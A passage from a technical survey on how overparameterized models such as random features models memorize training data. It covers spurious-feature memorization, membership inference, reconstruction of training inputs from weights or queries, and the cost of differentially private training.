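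Bombari and Mondelli formalized this kind of failure in a setting where each input has a useful part, which alone determines the label, and an irrelevant part, which is independent of the useful part and makes up a share α of the d coordinates. After training, someone queries the model with an input q that combines the irrelevant part of z1 with the useful part of a fresh, unrelated input. If the output still carries information about y1, the model has memorized the irrelevant part, meaning that it has tied y1 to a feature unrelated to that label.

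The identity from above answers the question almost at once. Suppose that the alignment A(q, z1) is close to a constant γ, whatever the example. Then

f(q) = f₋₁(q) + γ·(y1 − f₋₁(z1)).

The term f₋₁(q) contains no information about y1, because f₋₁ was trained without the example and q lacks the example's useful part. All the information is in the other term, which is γ times the difference between y1 and the output of f₋₁ on the example. If y1 is 1, f₋₁ outputs 0.4 on the example, and γ is 0.25, then training on the example raises the output on q by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

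Taking the covariance with y1, a measure of how far the two vary together, gives

Cov(f(q), y1) = γ·Cov(S(z1), y1) ≤ γ·√R·σ,

where R is the test error of f₋₁ and σ is the standard deviation of the labels. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combined with the fact that the mean square of S(z1) is R. A model that predicts well therefore cannot leak much through such a query, and at a given test error, γ decides how much can leak.

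The bound is only an upper limit on the covariance, so a large test error does not prove that the model has memorized anything. Suppose that the labels are 1 and −1 and that f₋₁ outputs 0.7 times the correct label plus independent noise of variance 0.27. The test error is 0.3² + 0.27 = 0.36, so the bound is 0.6γ, while the true covariance is 0.3γ. If f₋₁ instead outputs the full label plus independent noise of variance 0.36, the test error and the bound stay the same, but the covariance is zero. For a given γ, the covariance depends on how far the model shrinks its predictions towards zero. Minimum-norm solutions usually shrink them, so we should expect a positive covariance in practice, though the bound alone does not guarantee one.

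The first version of the work, from May 2023, presented the query as a privacy attack. The attacker knows part of a training record, such as a person's name, and tries to get the rest, such as the phone number. *Privacy at Interpolation*, a later version from the same year, kept this framing, whereas the final version, published at the ICML conference in 2024, treats the query as a measure of how much the model memorizes spurious features. The mathematics is the same in all of them. (Attacks that recover whole training inputs work differently, and the next section covers them.)

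### How large the alignment is

Everything now depends on whether γ really is a constant, and on its size. For the random features model Bombari and Mondelli proved that A(q, z1) does concentrate around a constant, which is at most 1 and satisfies

γ ≥ (μ2²α² + μ3²α³ + μ4²α⁴ + ...) / (μ1² + μ2² + μ3² + ...),

up to an error that vanishes as the sizes grow. The theorem needs p to be much larger than n, so that the model interpolates, and much smaller than d². It also needs centred data without extreme outliers, and a nonlinear activation of bounded slope, such as the ReLU or tanh.

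The powers of α come from the Hermite expansion. The query q and z1 share a fraction α of their coordinates, so their inputs to each neuron have correlation α, and the degree-l parts of the neuron's outputs have correlation α^l. An activation with most of its weight on high degrees therefore gives q and z1 very different features, unless α is close to 1. For φ = He₁ + He₂ the bound is α²/2, which is 0.125 when half the input is irrelevant and 0.031 when a quarter is. For φ = He₁ + He₄ the bound is α⁴/2, which is 0.031 and 0.002 in the same two cases. For the ReLU it is about 0.060 and 0.015.

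These are only lower bounds, and the true alignment can be several times larger. The sum in the numerator starts at l = 2 because the proof discards a positive term that comes from the linear part of the features. That term is μ1² times the squared length of what remains of the irrelevant part's linear features after projection off the other examples. If n is much smaller than d, the other examples span few of the d linear directions, so the projection removes almost nothing and the linear term μ1²α belongs in the numerator. If n is much larger than d but much smaller than d², the other examples span nearly all the linear directions, and the linear part drops out of both numerator and denominator.

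For NTK regression Bombari and Mondelli found the constant exactly:

γ = α·(μ1′²α + μ2′²α² + ...) / (μ1′² + μ2′² + ...),

where μ1′, μ2′, ... are the Hermite coefficients of the derivative of φ. The additional factor α arises because each NTK feature is a coordinate of the input times a function of a neuron's input, so that the overlap of the inputs counts once more. This theorem assumes n larger than d, a width of at most the order of d, and p = width × d much larger than n. For the two Hermite activations the constant is exactly α² and α⁴.

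| Activation | α | RF lower bound | RF, n much smaller than d | RF, n well between d and d² | NTK, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He₁ + He₂ | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| He₁ + He₂ | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.156 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| He₁ + He₄ | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| He₁ + He₄ | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.127 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With more data, the model can tie less of a label to the irrelevant part of the input, even without counting the drop in test error. Once n is well above d, the examples together determine the linear part of the model, so no single example can change it much. A single example can still change the nonlinear part.

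Gaussian equivalence also gives the wrong answer here. In the equivalent model, the nonlinear parts of q and z1 are independent noise, so the alignment would be zero when n is well above d. This doesn't affect the calculation of test error, because test inputs have nothing in common with training inputs. But when a query copies part of a training input, the true alignment is α² or α⁴.

None of the formulas for γ contains p. The random features theorem covers the range where p is much larger than n, so the test error is close to that of the kernel method and also hardly changes with p. Since both factors in the covariance bound are nearly constant in this range, making the model ten times wider would leave its memorization of irrelevant features about the same.

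### The experiments

Bombari and Mondelli tested the random features theory on Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000 and p = 100,000, using the sign of a linear function of the useful part as the label. They measured how often the sign of the model's output on the masked query matched the training label, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. As n grew, test accuracy rose and the query's success rate fell. The query succeeded more often at α = 0.5 than at α = 0.25, and more often with He₁ + He₂ than with He₁ + He₄, while neither choice visibly affected test accuracy. In a run with n = 200 and the ReLU, the success rate rose steadily with α. NTK regression with a width of 100, which also has 100,000 parameters, behaved the same way.

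These runs support the theory somewhat beyond its assumptions. He₁ + He₂ and He₁ + He₄ do not have bounded slope, so strictly the random features theorem does not cover them. The NTK theorem excludes both the ReLU and n = 200, which is less than d.

The experiments on real images used two classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each picture had an added border of random noise, 10 pixels wide for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, which took up more than half of the enlarged picture. The query kept the border of a training picture and set the original pixels to zero. Here too, the query's success fell as the test accuracy rose.

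They also trained all the layers of fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and a ResNet, which is a deeper convolutional network. On the full ten-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, where random guessing is 10% accurate, the two accuracies again moved in opposite directions. No theorem predicts this, because the identity S(z) = A(z, z1)·S(z1) assumes fixed features. The result is therefore the work's best evidence that the link between stability and memorized borders extends beyond random features.

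All these curves vary n, which lowers both the test error and the alignment in the random features model, so they cannot show how much each contributes. The experiments on Gaussian data also keep p fixed at 100,000, so only the formulas support the claim about width.

### Where the theory stops

The requirement that p be much smaller than d² comes from a concentration inequality in the proof. Since γ does not depend on p, the same constant probably holds for wider models, though no theorem in the work covers them. The implied limit on n is a more substantive restriction, because with n well past d² the other examples would also span the quadratic directions, and by the same reasoning the term μ2²α² should disappear. Common datasets stay below this limit. MNIST has 60,000 examples and a d² of about 615,000, while ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has 14 million examples and a d² of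 about 40 billion.

The assumption that the two parts are independent is harder to defend. Photographs of boats usually show water, so a model can learn from thousands of pictures that blue backgrounds go with boats. The term f₋₁(q) then carries information about y1, and a correct guess from the background no longer proves that the model memorized the particular picture. Comparing the answer with that of a model that never saw the picture solves this problem, since f(q) − f₋₁(q) is exactly S(q). *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) uses this kind of query on large image models. It crops the background from a training photograph and tries to infer the foreground object from the crop's nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025), discussed in the section on shifted test data, allows the two parts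 to be correlated.

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the irrelevant feature themselves. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in a corner or faint random noise over the whole picture, to a few training images of one class, and trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. Then they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose noticeably. With the strongest noise pattern, altering one to three images among 50,000 or more had a clear effect on all three datasets. Accuracy dropped significantly on images with the pattern but hardly changed on ordinary test images, so a standard evaluation would have missed the effect.

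Noise spread over the whole picture generally had a stronger effect than the small squares, as we would expect if the alignment grows with α. But the squares also had an effect, despite covering a tiny share of the picture. A likely reason is that the corner of an MNIST image is nearly always black, so the other examples do not span those pixels, and the projection that removes the linear part of the features leaves the square's part intact. The theorem excludes such data because it assumes that the inputs spread over all directions. When a rare feature lies in a direction absent from the other examples, the alignment can be much larger than the formulas for γ suggest.

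Yang and colleagues also found that weight decay, a ridge penalty on the weights, reduced the effect, as did adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs, but limiting the size of each example's gradient did not reduce it.

Some memorization of irrelevant detail may be unavoidable. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) measures memorization by mutual information, the number of bits that the trained model reveals about its training set. In a problem with binary inputs and only one example of a class, a successful learner has to retain a number of bits about that example that grows in proportion to the input dimension d. Most of those bits are irrelevant to the task, but the learner cannot tell from a single example which coordinates matter.

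## What can an attacker learn about the training data?

Leave-one-out stability compares a model trained with an example to a model trained without it. An attacker usually has only the first model and must infer the data from it. In membership inference, the attacker has a candidate example, such as one patient's file, and tries to tell whether it was in the training set. In reconstruction, the attacker has no candidate and tries to rebuild the training examples. More parameters can help the attacker with both, but reconstruction needs far more of them than membership inference does.

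### Was this example in the training set?

If the attacker knows the candidate's label, an interpolating model offers almost no protection, because it outputs the exact label on every training example and almost never does so on a new one. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) proved a similar result for regression in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They showed that when training makes the loss small, an attacker who checks only the loss is almost always right. They also showed that if the trained model depends on the data only through averages over all n training examples, the best attack's advantage over guessing is at most a constant divided by √n.

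The attacker often lacks the label, since people build models to predict labels they do not have. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) derives the best possible attack in this case for linear regression. The inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates. The labels are a random linear function of all d coordinates, with variance 1, plus noise of variance τ². The model uses only the first p coordinates, and p can vary up to d. The attacker receives either a random training input or a fresh one, with equal probability, along with the model's output on it. The attacker also knows n, the training method and the data distribution. The membership advantage is the share of members that the attacker flags as members minus the share of non-members flagged as members. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

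The best strategy is to work out how likely the output would be in each case and to choose the likelier one. For large sizes, the output is a Gaussian variable with mean zero in both cases, and only the variance differs. On a member, the interpolating model outputs the label, whose variance is about 1 + τ² whatever the value of p. On a non-member, the variance is about

n/d + n(1 + τ² − p/d)/(p − n − 1),

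which falls as p grows. Near p = 2n the two variances are equal, and the attacker can only guess. For larger p, the attacker should flag every output that lies further from zero than a certain cutoff. With n = 100, d = 3,000 and τ² = 1, the formulas give:

| p | Output variance, members | Output variance, non-members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Advantage | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
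| 200 | 2 | 1.99 | – | – | about 0 | 3.92 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.49 | 50% | 17% | 0.33 | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.22 | 60% | 12% | 0.49 | 2.15 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.07 | 73% | 6% | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Tan and colleagues checked the theory at these sizes by training on many random data sets, and the measured advantage agreed closely with it.

The last column limits what we can conclude. A model that always outputs zero has a test error of 2 here, so even the widest model has learned almost nothing. This is because 100 examples cannot determine 3,000 coefficients. The model's outputs are near zero on new inputs and equal to the noisy labels on training examples, and the attacker uses this difference.

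Tan and colleagues also found that the advantage rose with p once p was well above n. They used a ReLU random features model with 100 examples, 5,000 input dimensions and noise of variance 1. For each of 20 candidate inputs, they trained the model many times with the candidate and many times without it, then compared the histograms of the outputs. Here too, the model had too few examples to learn much of the target. If n is comparable to d or larger, the advantage should level off below 1. This is because, with d and n fixed, the model approaches a kernel method as p grows, so its outputs on new inputs keep a spread that reflects what it has learned.

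In the same linear setting, Tan and colleagues proved that a stronger ridge penalty increases the attacker's advantage when p is much larger than n, even though the penalty stops the model from fitting the labels exactly, which makes it a natural defence to try. The penalty shrinks the outputs on members, but it shrinks the outputs on non-members even more. For extremely large p, it multiplies nearly all outputs by the same factor, so the attacker only has to lower the cutoff by that factor.

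### When regularization reverses the effect of size

*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, studied classifiers that do learn their task. The group trained networks of different widths to classify customers' purchase records and CIFAR-10 images, and to translate sentences. The attacker now knew the label and flagged a candidate as training data if the model's loss on it was below a cutoff. The attacker set a separate cutoff for each candidate by training other models.

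When training stopped at the best validation accuracy, wider networks generally had lower test error but higher membership advantage, so they were more accurate and less private. However, wider networks had lower test error when each network stopped as soon as its advantage reached a fixed level, and lower advantage when each stopped at a fixed validation error. A wide network seems to learn the general pattern in fewer passes through the data, before it has fitted the individual examples closely. Training for longer can then reduce privacy without improving accuracy, since the advantage often kept rising after the test error had stopped falling.

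For the theory they used logistic regression with a ridge penalty, in which a few strong features carry the signal and a long tail of weak features carries none. This resembles the Gaussian equivalent of a random features model, where the independent noise plays the part of the tail. They extended the leave-one-out formula for ridge regression to other convex losses ℓ. The output on a training example z1 with label y1 is the number w that minimizes

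γ·ℓ(y1, w) + ½(w − f₋₁(z1))²,

where γ here is a positive number that depends on the sizes and the penalty. Training thus pulls the output from f₋₁(z1) towards the label, and a smaller γ means a weaker pull. With squared loss, ℓ = ½(w − y1)², the minimum is at (f₋₁(z1) + γ·y1)/(1 + γ), which is the ridge formula with γ in place of h.

They also proved that for any fixed λ, an attacker with a simple loss cutoff approaches an advantage of 1 as the tail grows longer. This does not rule out ridge penalties as a defense, because their training objective divides λ by p, so a fixed λ is a weaker penalty in a larger model. In their calculations, larger models had the better combination of privacy and accuracy when λ was tuned along with the size, though they do not claim that this holds in general. The effect of p on membership inference therefore depends on how the engineer sets the regularization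 as the model grows.

The best attacker in these theorems also knows the data distribution exactly. A real attacker has to estimate it from reference samples. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that matching a fully informed attacker can take many more reference samples than the training set contains.

A sufficiently accurate membership test also makes reconstruction possible if the attacker can list the possible examples. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) studies an attacker who designs the data distribution and so knows a list of candidates that includes every training example. The attacker tests every candidate and keeps those that pass. With 100 training examples and 100,000 candidates, the test must wrongly pass no more than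 about one non-member in a million. The attacker then keeps only true training examples with high probability, and recovers about half of the training set if the test detects half the members. This works for every learning algorithm. But nobody can list all possible photographs, so to rebuild images an attacker has to compute them from the weights.

### Why rebuilding the data takes about d·n parameters

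*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) studies how large a random features model must be before its weights determine the training inputs. It proposes a threshold of p ≈ dn, whereas fitting the labels needs only p ≈ n.

An attacker who knows θ̂, V and φ can treat the formula θ̂ = Φᵀc, where c holds n coefficients, as p equations, one for each weight. The unknowns are the n coefficients and the n inputs. If every input has the known length √d, each has d − 1 free coordinates, so there are n + n(d − 1) = dn unknowns. If p < dn, we should expect many different data sets to produce the same weights.

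The toy model from the first section has d = 2, n = 2 and p = 3, so its weights give three equations for four unknowns. The weights (2, −1, 1) came from the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 3 and 0. The inputs (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), with labels 2.4 and 1.8, have the same minimum-norm interpolator, so an attacker who sees only the weights cannot tell which data set the model was trained on.

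The toy model also shows that a large p does not guarantee reconstruction. When the input coordinates are positive, its three neurons all receive positive inputs, where the ReLU is linear. With a linear activation, reconstruction is impossible for any p, because the feature vectors Vx span the same space for any two sets of n inputs with the same span. Reconstruction therefore requires the nonlinear part of the activation to distinguish the examples.

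### What the theorems prove

The first theorem of Iurada and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows the span of the training feature vectors, meaning the set of all their linear combinations. The attacker looks for n candidate inputs of length √d whose feature vectors span all the training feature vectors. If n is at most proportional to d and p is much larger than dn·log²d, then with very high probability the distance from every such candidate to some training input is much smaller than √d.

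The proof starts with a candidate x̂. Since p is much larger than n, the n training feature vectors are linearly independent. The n candidates' feature vectors span the same space, so φ(Vx̂) is a combination of the training feature vectors with some coefficients a₁, ..., aₙ. Next, compare the nonlinear parts of the features on both sides. Different training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and their nonlinear parts are even more nearly so. Two facts follow:

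- Each coefficient aᵢ is approximately the similarity between the nonlinear parts of x̂ and training input xᵢ.
- The squares of the coefficients add up to about 1, because the nonlinear parts of all inputs have about the same length.

A candidate that blends several training inputs cannot satisfy both conditions. If x̂ lies halfway between x₁ and x₂, its correlation with each is 0.71. If the nonlinear part is purely cubic, the similarities are then 0.71³ ≈ 0.35 each, and their squares add up to only 0.25. The sum reaches 1 only if x̂ lines up with a single training input, and parts of degree higher than three make the sum for a blend even smaller.

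The condition on p comes from the requirement that these approximations hold for every possible x̂ at once, because the attacker's search might end anywhere. The random errors are of order √(dn/p), up to logarithmic factors, and vanish only when p is much larger than dn. (Bombari and colleagues meet the same threshold when they ask for smooth fits, as the section on small input changes explains.)

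The first theorem allows two candidates to be near the same training input while another training input has no candidate near it. The second theorem rules this out, but only for n = 2. If both candidates were near x₁, any combination of their feature vectors would be close to a combination of the features of x₁ and their rate of change, neither of which contains the higher-degree part of the features of x₂. For three or more examples, the number of ways to have duplicates grows quickly, and the proof would have to treat each separately. Iurada and colleagues suspect that the same idea works for every n.

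The theorems also restrict the activation. Its constant and quadratic Hermite coefficients must be zero, and at least one odd-degree and one even-degree coefficient of degree three or higher must be nonzero. The condition on degrees fixes the sign of the inputs. A purely even or purely odd activation gives x and −x the same features up to sign, so the span is the same for both. The ReLU fails the condition on degrees because removing its constant and linear terms leaves |z|/2 − 0.399, which is even. Only the linear part distinguishes an image from its negative, and this is not always enough. In one run with the ReLU, several of the reconstructed photographs came out as negatives. With the same random seed and the activation ReLU(z) + tanh(z), none did.

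### The attack in practice

A real attacker has θ̂, which is a single vector in the span, and does not have the span itself. Iurada and colleagues therefore choose candidates to minimize the reconstruction loss,

‖θ̂ − (projection of θ̂ onto the span of the candidates' feature vectors)‖².

The true training set makes this loss zero. Other candidates might too, because the span of their features can contain θ̂ without containing each training feature vector, so the theorems do not apply directly. Iurada and colleagues tested whether this matters by running the attack until the loss was practically zero, then measuring how far the true training features lay from the candidates' span. The distance was large for p below dn and dropped sharply above it. For p only moderately larger than dn, nobody has proved that every set of candidates with zero loss is the training set. Nor has anyone proved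 that gradient descent finds a set with zero loss, since the loss is not convex.

The attack starts from n random Gaussian candidates, moves them by gradient descent and rescales each to length √d after every step. In the main experiment, Iurada and colleagues trained random features models with the ReLU on 100 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and trucks. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072 and dn = 307,200. The training error vanished once p passed n = 100. The reconstruction error, which is the average distance between the true images and the best-matching candidates, ignoring the sign of the image, dropped only when p was of order dn. At p = 10dn, or about 3 million, all 100 rebuilt images looked almost identical to the originals. Iurada and colleagues found the same two thresholds with random points on a sphere, and also rebuilt 20 larger photographs with d = 12,288.

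Training with a ridge penalty or the logistic loss hardly protected the data, since the threshold stayed about the same. The effect of a fixed ridge penalty λ disappears in wide models because the eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ grow in proportion to p. Pruning, which sets many weights to zero after training, raised the number of parameters that the attack needed. The attacker does not have to know the number of training images n. With too few candidates the results were blends of several images, and with 60 candidates for 50 images the extra ten were duplicates. The attacker can therefore add candidates until the first duplicate appears.

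Iurada and colleagues also attacked networks in which training had changed every layer. This attack requires the trained weights of all layers and the starting weights of the last one. It searches for inputs whose final features span the change in the last layer's weights. The method would be exact if the features stayed fixed during training, but they do so only approximately. Even so, for two-layer networks and ResNets trained on 10 images, the reconstruction error began to fall once the number of last-layer weights exceeded dn = 30,720. The attack also recovered recognizable copies of all 100 images used to train a two-layer network with 4dn last-layer weights, or about 123,000 neurons for ten output classes.

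These networks are extremely wide for such small data sets. The full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so dn is 153.6 million, 500 times the largest value in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A standard ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, with only about 5,000 in the last layer. If the law holds at that scale, an attacker could not rebuild the whole data set from such a network, although membership inference does work on it.

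### Other guarantees

Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, closed part of the gap between the theorems and the attack. They proved that in a sufficiently wide random features model, an exact minimizer of the reconstruction loss includes, for each training example, a candidate close to it. The attacker needs only the weights and the architecture, and the result holds for any n. It requires a bounded activation, which excludes the ReLU. It also requires that the training examples lie some distance apart and that no coefficient in c is too close to zero.

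The bound requires a width p that grows with d times the fourth power of (‖c‖₁ + ‖ĉ‖₁)/c_min, where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, ĉ holds the coefficients that the attack finds, and c_min is the lower limit on the size of the true ones. If all the coefficients have the same size, this ratio is 2n, so the required width grows like d·n⁴. For 100 examples, that is at least a million times larger than dn. The bound is probably far from tight, because the experiments succeed with p around 10dn.

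Tansley and colleagues also proved that if the data lie in a subspace of dimension k, then k replaces d in the bound. An attacker can often find this subspace when training also changes the first layer. Each update to a first-layer neuron is a combination of training inputs, so the total change spans the directions of the data. On synthetic data with 30 relevant directions out of 60, using the subspace roughly halved the width the attack needed. A random features model does not reveal the subspace in this way, because its first layer never changes.

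*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which activations allow reconstruction from two-layer networks with both layers trained. Classifiers trained with the logistic loss end up with weights that are combinations of gradients at the examples closest to the decision boundary. With the activation z, these weights depend on the data only through a weighted sum of the inputs, and with z² only through a weighted sum of the matrices xxᵀ. Very different data sets can share either sum. With z³ or a higher power, the weights almost surely determine the examples closest to the boundary, provided that the inputs are linearly independent and the network is wide enough. For z³ this means at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, or about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 images.

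Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical about attacks on trained networks. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, they proved that without prior knowledge about the data, infinitely many other data sets can fit the attack's equations, including some arbitrarily far from the true one. The random features theorems avoid this partly by assuming that the attacker knows the length of every input, which is prior knowledge.

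An attacker can also reconstruct training data without seeing the weights. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) attacks kernel methods, the infinite-width limit of random features models, using only their outputs. The attacker builds a second kernel model and adjusts its training inputs and weights until the two models agree on a set of query points. The paper proves that, for a wide class of kernels, any perfect match on more than n(d + 2) random queries contains every training input exactly. This threshold is nearly the same as the earlier one, but it counts queries instead of parameters. A random features model of finite width is even simpler to attack if the attacker knows V and φ, because the output is linear in θ and p suitable queries determine all the weights.

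In experiments on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the attack recovered 81% from a model with the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with distance. It recovered 68% with the Gaussian kernel and 23% with an NTK, most of the latter in poor quality. Using 700 candidates for the 500 images raised the Laplace result to 97%.

| Result | What the attacker uses | Size needed | What the theorem guarantees |
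|---|---|---|---|
| Iurada and colleagues | V, φ and the span of the training features | p ≫ dn·log²d | every candidate is near a training input; no duplicates for n = 2 |
| Tansley and colleagues | V, φ and θ̂ | p of order d·n⁴ if the coefficients are equal in size | every training input has a candidate nearby |
| Barzilai and colleagues | the kernel and the model's outputs | more than n(d + 2) queries | exact recovery of all inputs |
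| Shen and colleagues | all weights of a trained two-layer network with activation z³ | at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons | recovery of the examples nearest the boundary |

All four theorems concern models that predict labels and assume that the attacker solves the search problem perfectly. The next section covers training methods that limit what any attacker can learn, and a later section covers copying by image generators.

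### Between n and d·n

The theory is incomplete when p is between n and dn, as it is for most practical models. Iurada and colleagues suspect that an attacker cannot rebuild the whole data set in this range. At fixed numerical precision, the weights hold a number of bits proportional to p, while the data hold a number proportional to dn. The argument is weaker for highly structured data such as photographs, which compress well. The result on subspaces also suggests that the relevant dimension may be smaller than d.

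Rebuilding a single example can be much easier. An attacker who already has the other n − 1 examples can train θ̂₋₁ on them and subtract it from θ̂. This leaves a multiple of u, the part of the missing example's features outside the span of the others. The attacker then has p equations for about d unknowns, so the attack may work even when p is far below dn. This attacker already has almost all the training data, but privacy guarantees for individuals often have to cover such a case.

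We don't yet know what an attacker can recover without this knowledge. Iurada and colleagues suggest looking at outliers, which models tend to memorize in the sense of depending strongly on them. Their theorems exclude data with extreme outliers, so some unusual examples might be recoverable even when p is well below dn.

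## What does differential privacy cost a very large model?

An attacker who has all but one of the training examples may be able to compute the missing one from the weights, and future attackers may use methods nobody has thought of yet. Differential privacy provides a guarantee against all of these attackers. It adds randomness to training so that the same model would have been almost as likely without any one person's data.

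Two data sets are adjacent if they differ in one example. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for all adjacent data sets D and D′ and every set S of possible trained models. Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. For example, let S contain the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain patient was in a hospital's files. If the attacker reaches this conclusion 10% of the time when the patient was not in the files, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the attacker reaches it at most 27% of the time when the patient was. Applying the inequality in both directions limits the membership advantage from the previous section to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 for ε = 0.1, 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.96 for ε = 4.

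According to Bombari and Mondelli, practitioners usually choose ε between 1 and 8 and δ below 1/n. The limit on δ matters because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen training record in full satisfies differential privacy with δ = 1/n. The minimum-norm interpolator does not satisfy differential privacy for any useful ε and δ, because its training involves no randomness that could hide a change in the data.

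The usual measure of how much privacy increases test error is the excess population risk, which is the test error of the private model minus that of a non-private baseline. Bombari and Mondelli use the minimum-norm interpolator as the baseline. A model that always outputs zero has a test error of constant order, so an upper bound on the excess risk is informative only if it is well below constant order.

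### Gradient descent with clipping and noise

The standard way to train a network privately changes gradient descent in three ways. First, at each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on each training example separately and clips it, which means shortening any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C. Second, after averaging the clipped gradients and taking a step, it adds Gaussian noise to every weight. Third, it stops after a fixed number of steps, usually long before the model fits the training labels.

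In the toy model from the first section, the example with features (1, 0, 1) and label 3 has the gradient (−6, 0, −6) at θ = 0, whose length is about 8.5. Clipping with C = 2 shortens it to about (−1.4, 0, −1.4), which keeps its direction but limits the example's influence on the step.

The limits on gradient length and training time determine how much noise the algorithm needs. Exchanging one example for another changes the average gradient by at most 2C/n. Let t be the training time, meaning the number of steps times the step size. Over the whole training, the exchange can push the weights by a distance of up to about 2Ct/n. The noise has to hide this push, so its standard deviation in each weight must be larger than the push by a factor of about 1/ε. The exact formula in Bombari and Mondelli is

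(2Ct/n) · √(8 log(1/δ)) / ε.

This guarantee holds for every possible data set, including one with extreme outliers, because clipping limits the gradient whatever the example looks like.

### Why the older bounds fail for large models

The noise has to affect all p weights, because an unknown example could push them in any direction. If the noise in each weight has standard deviation s, the noise vector has a length of about s√p. Suppose that the loss changes by at most L when the weights move by one unit. The noise can then raise the loss by up to L·s·√p, which grows with p. Most older bounds rest on this kind of reasoning. Bombari and Mondelli review many of them, including a 2019 bound by Bassily and colleagues on the excess population risk of order

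βL · (1/√n + √p/(nε)),

where β is the diameter of the region that the weights have to stay in. If βL is 1, n is 50,000 and ε is 1, the second term is 0.002 for p = 10,000 and reaches 1 at p = 2.5 billion.

The bound is much worse for the random features model, because βL is not 1. The minimum-norm interpolator has length about √(n/p), and other weight vectors of that length can give outputs as large as √n. With squared loss, this makes βL of order n, so the bound is larger than √n for every p.

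The √p comes from a worst case in which the noise vector points in the most harmful direction, which random noise rarely does. The output at x is φ(Vx)·θ, so only the component of the noise along φ(Vx) changes it, and the typical change is s·‖φ(Vx)‖. Later bounds for models that are linear in their weights use this, and some replace p with the number of directions the features span, or with n if that is smaller. Even so, Bombari and Mondelli calculate that for random features these bounds are of order 1/ε at best, which at ε = 1 is no better than always predicting zero.

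Some bounds still grow with p. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) studies a method that adds a random linear term to the loss and then runs ordinary gradient descent. Its bound on the excess risk contains p times the variance of the added term, divided by the curvature of the loss.

In practice, some engineers train fewer parameters when they need privacy, or restrict the updates to a low-dimensional space. Others have had better results with larger models. For example, De and colleagues reported in 2022 that private image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet improved with size after careful tuning of the training settings.

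### A bound without p

Bombari and Mondelli proved in 2025 that, for a random features model trained by private gradient descent, the excess population risk is at most of order

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^(3/2)),

up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not contain p. It goes to zero when n is much larger than d and much smaller than d^(3/2), and ε is much larger than d/n. So ε itself can go to zero, provided that it does so slowly enough. Bombari and Mondelli call this "privacy for free".

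The number of parameters, p, cancels because of how the clipping length and the training time depend on it. With squared loss, the gradient on one example is 2(f(x) − y)·φ(Vx). The feature vector φ(Vx) has p entries of typical size one, so its length is about √p. A clipping length C of about √p therefore leaves most gradients nearly intact.

The eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ determine how long to train. Gradient descent fits the labels along each eigenvector at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue divided by n. When n lies between d and d^(3/2), ΦΦᵀ has d large eigenvalues of order np/d, which come from the linear part of the features, and n − d smaller ones of order p, which come from the nonlinear remainder. The model learns the linear part in time of order d/p. Fitting the rest of the labels takes time of order n/p, which is n/d times as long, and hardly improves the test error in this range of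 n, so the algorithm can stop at t ≈ d/p.

Putting C ≈ √p and t ≈ d/p into the noise formula, and leaving out constants and logarithms, gives each weight noise of size

Ct/(nε) ≈ √p · (d/p) / (nε) = d/(√p · nε).

The output at a new input adds up the noise from all p weights. This multiplies the noise by the norm of the feature vector, which is again √p, so the output noise is d/(nε) at every width. The table shows this for d = 100, n = 2,000 and ε = 4.

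| p | Clipping length √p | Training time d/p | Noise per weight | Noise in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.000125 | 0.0125 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000125 | 0.0125 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000125 | 0.0125 |

With δ = 1/n, the constants in the noise formula multiply the last column by about 16. The output noise is then about 0.2, which adds about 0.04 to the test error. A wider model has noise in more weights, but it also learns faster, so each example has less time to influence it.

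### How the proof works

Clipping makes training hard to analyse because a clipped gradient is no longer a linear function of the weights. Bombari and Mondelli avoid this difficulty by setting the clipping threshold C to √p·log²n, slightly larger than necessary, and proving that no gradient ever reaches this length.

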